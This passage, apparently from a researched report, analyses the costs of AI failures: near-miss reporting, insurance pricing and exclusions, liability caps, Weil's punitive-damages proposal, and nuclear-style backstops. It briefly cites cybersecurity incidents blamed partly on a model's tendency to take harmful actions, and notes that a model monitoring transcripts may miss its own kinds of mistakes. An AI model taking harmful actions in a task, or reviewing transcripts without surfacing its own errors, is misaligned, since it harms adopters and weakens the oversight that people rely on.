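Compliance can be expensive for small adopters. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. This is 2 to 4 cents per decision for a system that makes 1 million decisions, but €24 to €40 per decision for one that makes 1,000, which might be more than the system saves. Suppliers can lower the cost by doing the shared part of the work once for all their customers.

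Developers have to pay people to read the reports. If 1,000 adopters each reported 200 near misses a year and each report took ten minutes to assess, the work would occupy about 20 full-time employees. Software could do much of the sorting. In Anthropic's wider search for cybersecurity incidents, a first scan picked out about 2% of the transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. However, a model may overlook the same kinds of mistakes it makes itself, so people would still have to check a sample.

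Reporting near misses could cost an adopter little compared with the risk. The firm that recorded 200 near misses a year faced an expected loss of $10,000 from each. If each report took $50 of staff time, reporting them all would cost $10,000 a year. The firm would recover that cost if the reports helped the developer prevent one of the firm's near misses each year, and the other 999 adopters would benefit from the same repair.

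## Can insurance and liability law cover both kinds of failure?

Some failures will happen however well developers and adopters divide the work, and somebody has to pay for them. Insurance works best for losses like the $50 million one in the worked example, which could ruin a firm but not an insurer with many customers. It is less useful for minor errors, which a firm can budget for, and for disasters larger than the insurance industry can afford.

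### How insurers price the two kinds

An insurer sets a premium by estimating a customer's expected claims and adding a margin for expenses, profit and risk. If the margin is 30% of the premium, a firm would pay about $286,000 a year to cover $200,000 of minor errors, which is a poor deal for losses it knows it will have. Most policies therefore include a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer pays.

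With the same margin, insuring against the $50 million loss would cost $7.1 million a year if one task in 10 million causes it, and $71,000 if one in a billion does. An insurer with 1,000 such customers could soon learn which rate was right, as a developer could. Customers also have a better reason to report a loss to an insurer than to a developer, because they want the money.

Insurers don't yet have such records for AI. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk. For example, losses should be random, frequent enough to estimate and no larger than insurers can pay, and the customer should not know much more about the risk than the insurer. The most serious problems it found all concerned pricing. It expects AI losses to become frequent enough to price in the medium term, but this is more likely for moderate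 losses than for the rarest ones.

### Why insurers fear many claims at once

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss caused by one company's AI agent, but not a supplier's mistake that caused 1,000 losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*).

The earlier example of 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $5 million outage, shows why. If the outages are independent, an insurer covering all the firms will face claims above $100 million in fewer than one year in 500. The table compares this case with one in which the firms can only fail together, and assumes that investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their capital at risk.

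| | Independent outages | All firms fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Amount the insurer must be able to pay | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Capital needed beyond a year's expected claims | $50 million | $4.95 billion |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | $52,500 | $297,500 |

Many firms would refuse to pay six times their expected loss. Insurers usually pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. A reinsurer can balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, because the two rarely happen together. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in a paper that flaws in a widely used AI model could cause losses across many industries and countries at once (described in Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

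Insurers can also exclude such events. Tom's Hardware reported that Chubb, a large insurer, has agreed to cover some AI incidents but not those that could affect many customers at once. Such a policy might cover an adopter for its own agent's mistake but not for a faulty update from the developer, even if both caused the same loss.

Many claims can also arise at a single firm. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that approves a run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. How much the insurer pays can then depend heavily on how the policy defines a single loss. Suppose 5,000 customers each claim $2,000, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible. If the deductible applies to each claim, the insurer pays nothing. If the policy treats all the claims as one loss, the insurer pays $9.99 million.

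### The market at the end of 2026

Most insurance for AI failures is still "silent", meaning it comes from ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies hold more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, and that insurers haven't priced most of it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led their study, sells AI insurance. Some people in the industry call these warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

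#### Exclusions

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover harm to other people. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. One narrower exclusion removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the other applies to harm from products and completed work.

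Insurers moved quickly to obtain these exclusions. State regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, according to a news report cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

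That count does not show how many customers have lost cover. The insurer AIG, for instance, sought permission for an exclusion but said it had no immediate plans to use it. A lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

Some exclusions are broader than ISO's. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a customer could lose cover because a lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

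Even if no exclusion applies, a firm may have no policy that covers the failure. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide for risk managers, matches common AI failures to existing types of policy. The table gives some of its examples.

| Failure | Policy most likely to pay | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| An attack makes a chatbot reveal customers' data | Cyber | The policy may not cover this kind of attack or liability for privacy |
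| Wrong instructions cost a customer money | Professional liability | The customer must show that they relied on the instructions |
| An AI supplier's outage stops work | Cyber | The policy may not cover suppliers' failures |
| An AI tool pays the wrong person | Crime or professional liability | Many crime policies cover fraud but not mistakes |

#### Dedicated policies

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. CSIS reports that Armilla AI covers poor performance, invented answers and regulatory violations up to $25 million per customer, and that AIUC offers up to $50 million. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a policy for small firms that covers liability for AI agents (Insurance Business, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

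The highest of these limits would be just enough to cover the $50 million loss in the worked example, but would cover only about a ninth of Knight Capital's loss. Insurers who add AI to ordinary policies may set much lower limits. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act up to 2.5% of a policy's overall limit, which would be $250,000 on a $10 million policy.

Developers need far more cover than this, and they can't get enough either. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times that amount, and is paying it from its own funds.

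An adopter usually cannot recover much of a loss from the AI's developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, though several protect customers against copyright claims. A firm that pays $300,000 a year for its agent could therefore recover at most $300,000 of a $50 million loss.

CSIS fears that the shortage of cover will slow the adoption of AI. It recommends that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that funded the study. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such fears are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market is likely to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer limits in the billions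 by 2030 if the industry coordinates, which would require current limits to grow at least twentyfold in about three years.

### Does insurance prevent failures?

Insurance can weaken a firm's reasons to prevent losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the firm in the worked example had full cover, the $300,000 backups would save it nothing unless they reduced its premium. At the higher rate of large losses, the backups would save the insurer $4.5 million a year, so the insurer could offer a large discount for them or refuse to cover a firm without backups.

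This works only if the insurer can check that the backups exist and are separate from the live data. AIUC requires its customers to obtain a safety certificate backed by quarterly outside tests. Cyber insurers had similar opportunities to demand better security, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS cites, concluded that they mostly competed on price and breadth of cover instead. A new AI insurer trying to win customers may be tempted to do the same.

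### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

Suppose a small developer has $60 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But the developer can lose only $60 million, so the risk costs it just $600,000 a year on average. It would refuse to buy a $2 million safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the expected harm is five times the safeguard's price.

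Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it cannot pay what a court orders. The firm also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller unless it can get the harm below $60 million, since it would lose the same amount whether the harm was $500 million or $1 billion.

Larger developers would have more to lose, but none could pay for a disaster as costly as the COVID-19 pandemic, and no one could sue after human extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI probably comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

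Under US law, victims generally have to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Not building or releasing the system does not count as such a precaution. Weil therefore proposes making developers strictly liable for some AI harms, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. But strict liability alone would not help when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

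### Weil's proposal

Weil's solution is to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe before it happens. When AI causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, and that harm is linked to the risk of a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

extra damages per case = (probability of catastrophe × harm) ÷ probability of a compensable case

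Suppose an AI system has a one in 1 million chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm that nobody could compensate. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. If the system also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing harm that can be compensated, the developer would have to pay an extra $100 million in damages each time that happened to bear the $100,000 a year on average.

Now suppose the ordinary compensation in each case is $10 million, and a $40,000 safeguard would halve both risks for a year.

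| | Ordinary compensation only | With the extra damages |
|---|---|---|
| Award in each compensable case | $10 million | $110 million |
| Developer's expected payments per year | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| What the safeguard saves the developer | $5,000 | $55,000 |

The safeguard prevents an expected $55,000 of harm, so it is worth buying. A developer that considered only its own costs would buy it under Weil's rule but not under ordinary compensation.

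#### Who would estimate the probability?

A court would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. The extra damages in this example would be $1 billion if that chance were one in 100,000, but $1 million if it were one in 100 million. The developer often has the best evidence, and it would have a strong incentive to argue for a low estimate.

Ordinary compensation in effect treats the probability of a catastrophe as zero, but a court that included that probability in damages and overestimated it a thousandfold could close a firm whose product was fairly safe. Estimates of how often compensable cases occur should improve as cases accumulate, but the probability of a catastrophe may remain a guess.

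Courts probably could not adopt the rule on their own. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is ten times the compensation, and the same award would be 100 times if the compensation were $1 million instead of $10 million. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and it would also let developers know the rule before the first case.

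#### Do the smaller cases share the catastrophe's causes?

The rule could reward the wrong precautions. Suppose a $40,000 filter prevents every compensable case but does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. The developer would save $110,000 a year by installing it. The expected $100,000 of catastrophic harm would remain, and courts would no longer have any cases in which to charge the developer for it.

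Weil replied to a similar objection by limiting the extra damages to cases where the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right test, but courts may find it hard to apply. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, for example, a court would have to decide whether the cause that mattered was the configuration error or the model's tendency to take harmful actions.

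Some catastrophic failures, such as the hidden failures described earlier, may have no milder form. Weil accepts that the proposal would work poorly if developers expected few smaller cases.

#### Could the developer pay?

The developer with $60 million could not pay a $110 million award in full. Its expected payments would be $60,000 a year instead of $110,000, so halving the risk would save it only $30,000. It would not buy the safeguard, which costs $40,000. Without the proposal, halving the risk would save the developer only $5,000, so the proposal reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not remove it.

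If compensable cases were more frequent, with a one in ten chance each year, the extra damages would need to be only $1 million per case, which the developer could pay. The rule therefore works best when a catastrophe has common, milder forms.

Under the usual rules, the extra damages would also go to the victims of the smaller harm. These damages would discourage the developer from taking risks, but would not build a fund for the victims of a later catastrophe.

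Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability makes developers pay for the risks they create. This argument is strong for harms that often occur in milder forms. If a catastrophe has no such milder forms, courts have nothing to act on before it happens, and regulation seems more promising.

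### Other ways to pay for a catastrophe

Governments and companies can arrange the money in advance, but each method changes developers' incentives differently.

| Method | Who pays after a disaster | Effect on a developer's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, up to a limit | Good if the premium reflects the risk, but little effect above the limit |
| Industry pool | All the members | Each pays only part of the cost of its own disaster, but has a reason to check the others |
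| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Good if a safer developer pays less interest |
| State backstop | Taxpayers | Poor unless the state charges for the risk |

#### Mandatory insurance

Suppose the small developer with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm had to buy $500 million of insurance. Its premium would include at least $5 million a year for expected claims. A safeguard that removed the risk would save the developer most of that amount, so it would have good reason to spend $2 million on the safeguard.

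Weil would require developers of advanced AI to buy insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at an affordable price. The insurer might be more cautious than a developer that underestimates the danger. However, if the law required far more coverage than insurers were willing to sell, it would in effect ban developers from training or releasing these models.

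#### Industry pools

Trout and colleagues suggest that the most advanced developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If five developers shared all losses equally, each would pay a fifth of the losses from a disaster it caused. Each would have less incentive to prevent a disaster than if it had to pay in full, but it may have more than if it were uninsured and would go bankrupt after paying a twentieth. Members would also have a financial reason to inspect one another, though competitors may not want to reveal their models and security.

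Five members would be too few to spread the risk widely, and a weakness in a method they all used could harm them all at once.

#### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer or developer could borrow, say, $500 million from investors by issuing a catastrophe bond. If no disaster happened before a set date, the investors would get their money back with extra interest. If one did, the issuer would keep some or all of the money to pay claims. Investors would know in advance the most they could lose, and the money would already be available when a disaster occurred.

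If investors wanted an extra 4% a year, the cover would cost $20 million a year. A developer that convinced them its model was safer could pay less. But investors like these bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock market crashes. An AI disaster might cause a crash, so investors might demand much more interest. Some AI disasters could also be hard to define precisely enough for a bond.

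#### State backstops

Private insurers were unwilling to cover nuclear power on their own, so the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each plant operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer of coverage. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain that the law limits the industry's liability to the insurance available to it. Victims can get money quickly, but an accident can cause more harm than the liability limit covers.

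An operator has no financial reason to prevent damage above that limit, apart from the loss of its own plant and reputation. The contributions still give every operator a reason to care about safety at other plants.

Trout and colleagues have sketched a version for AI. CSIS describes it as about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the pool held $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would leave taxpayers or victims to cover $79.5 billion. The state could charge developers in advance for that risk, but to set the charge it would need the same uncertain estimate of the probability of disaster that a court would need to apply Weil's rule.

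The United States also backs insurance against terrorism, under a law passed after the September 2001 attacks. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues warn that this scheme works as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. CSIS therefore prefers the nuclear model, in which the industry pays before the government does.

A nuclear accident happens at one of roughly a hundred known reactors, but a faulty AI model could harm thousands of firms in different ways. An AI backstop would have to define in advance which of those losses belonged to the same disaster. Vague wording can cause long disputes, as it did after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's highest court heard the case.
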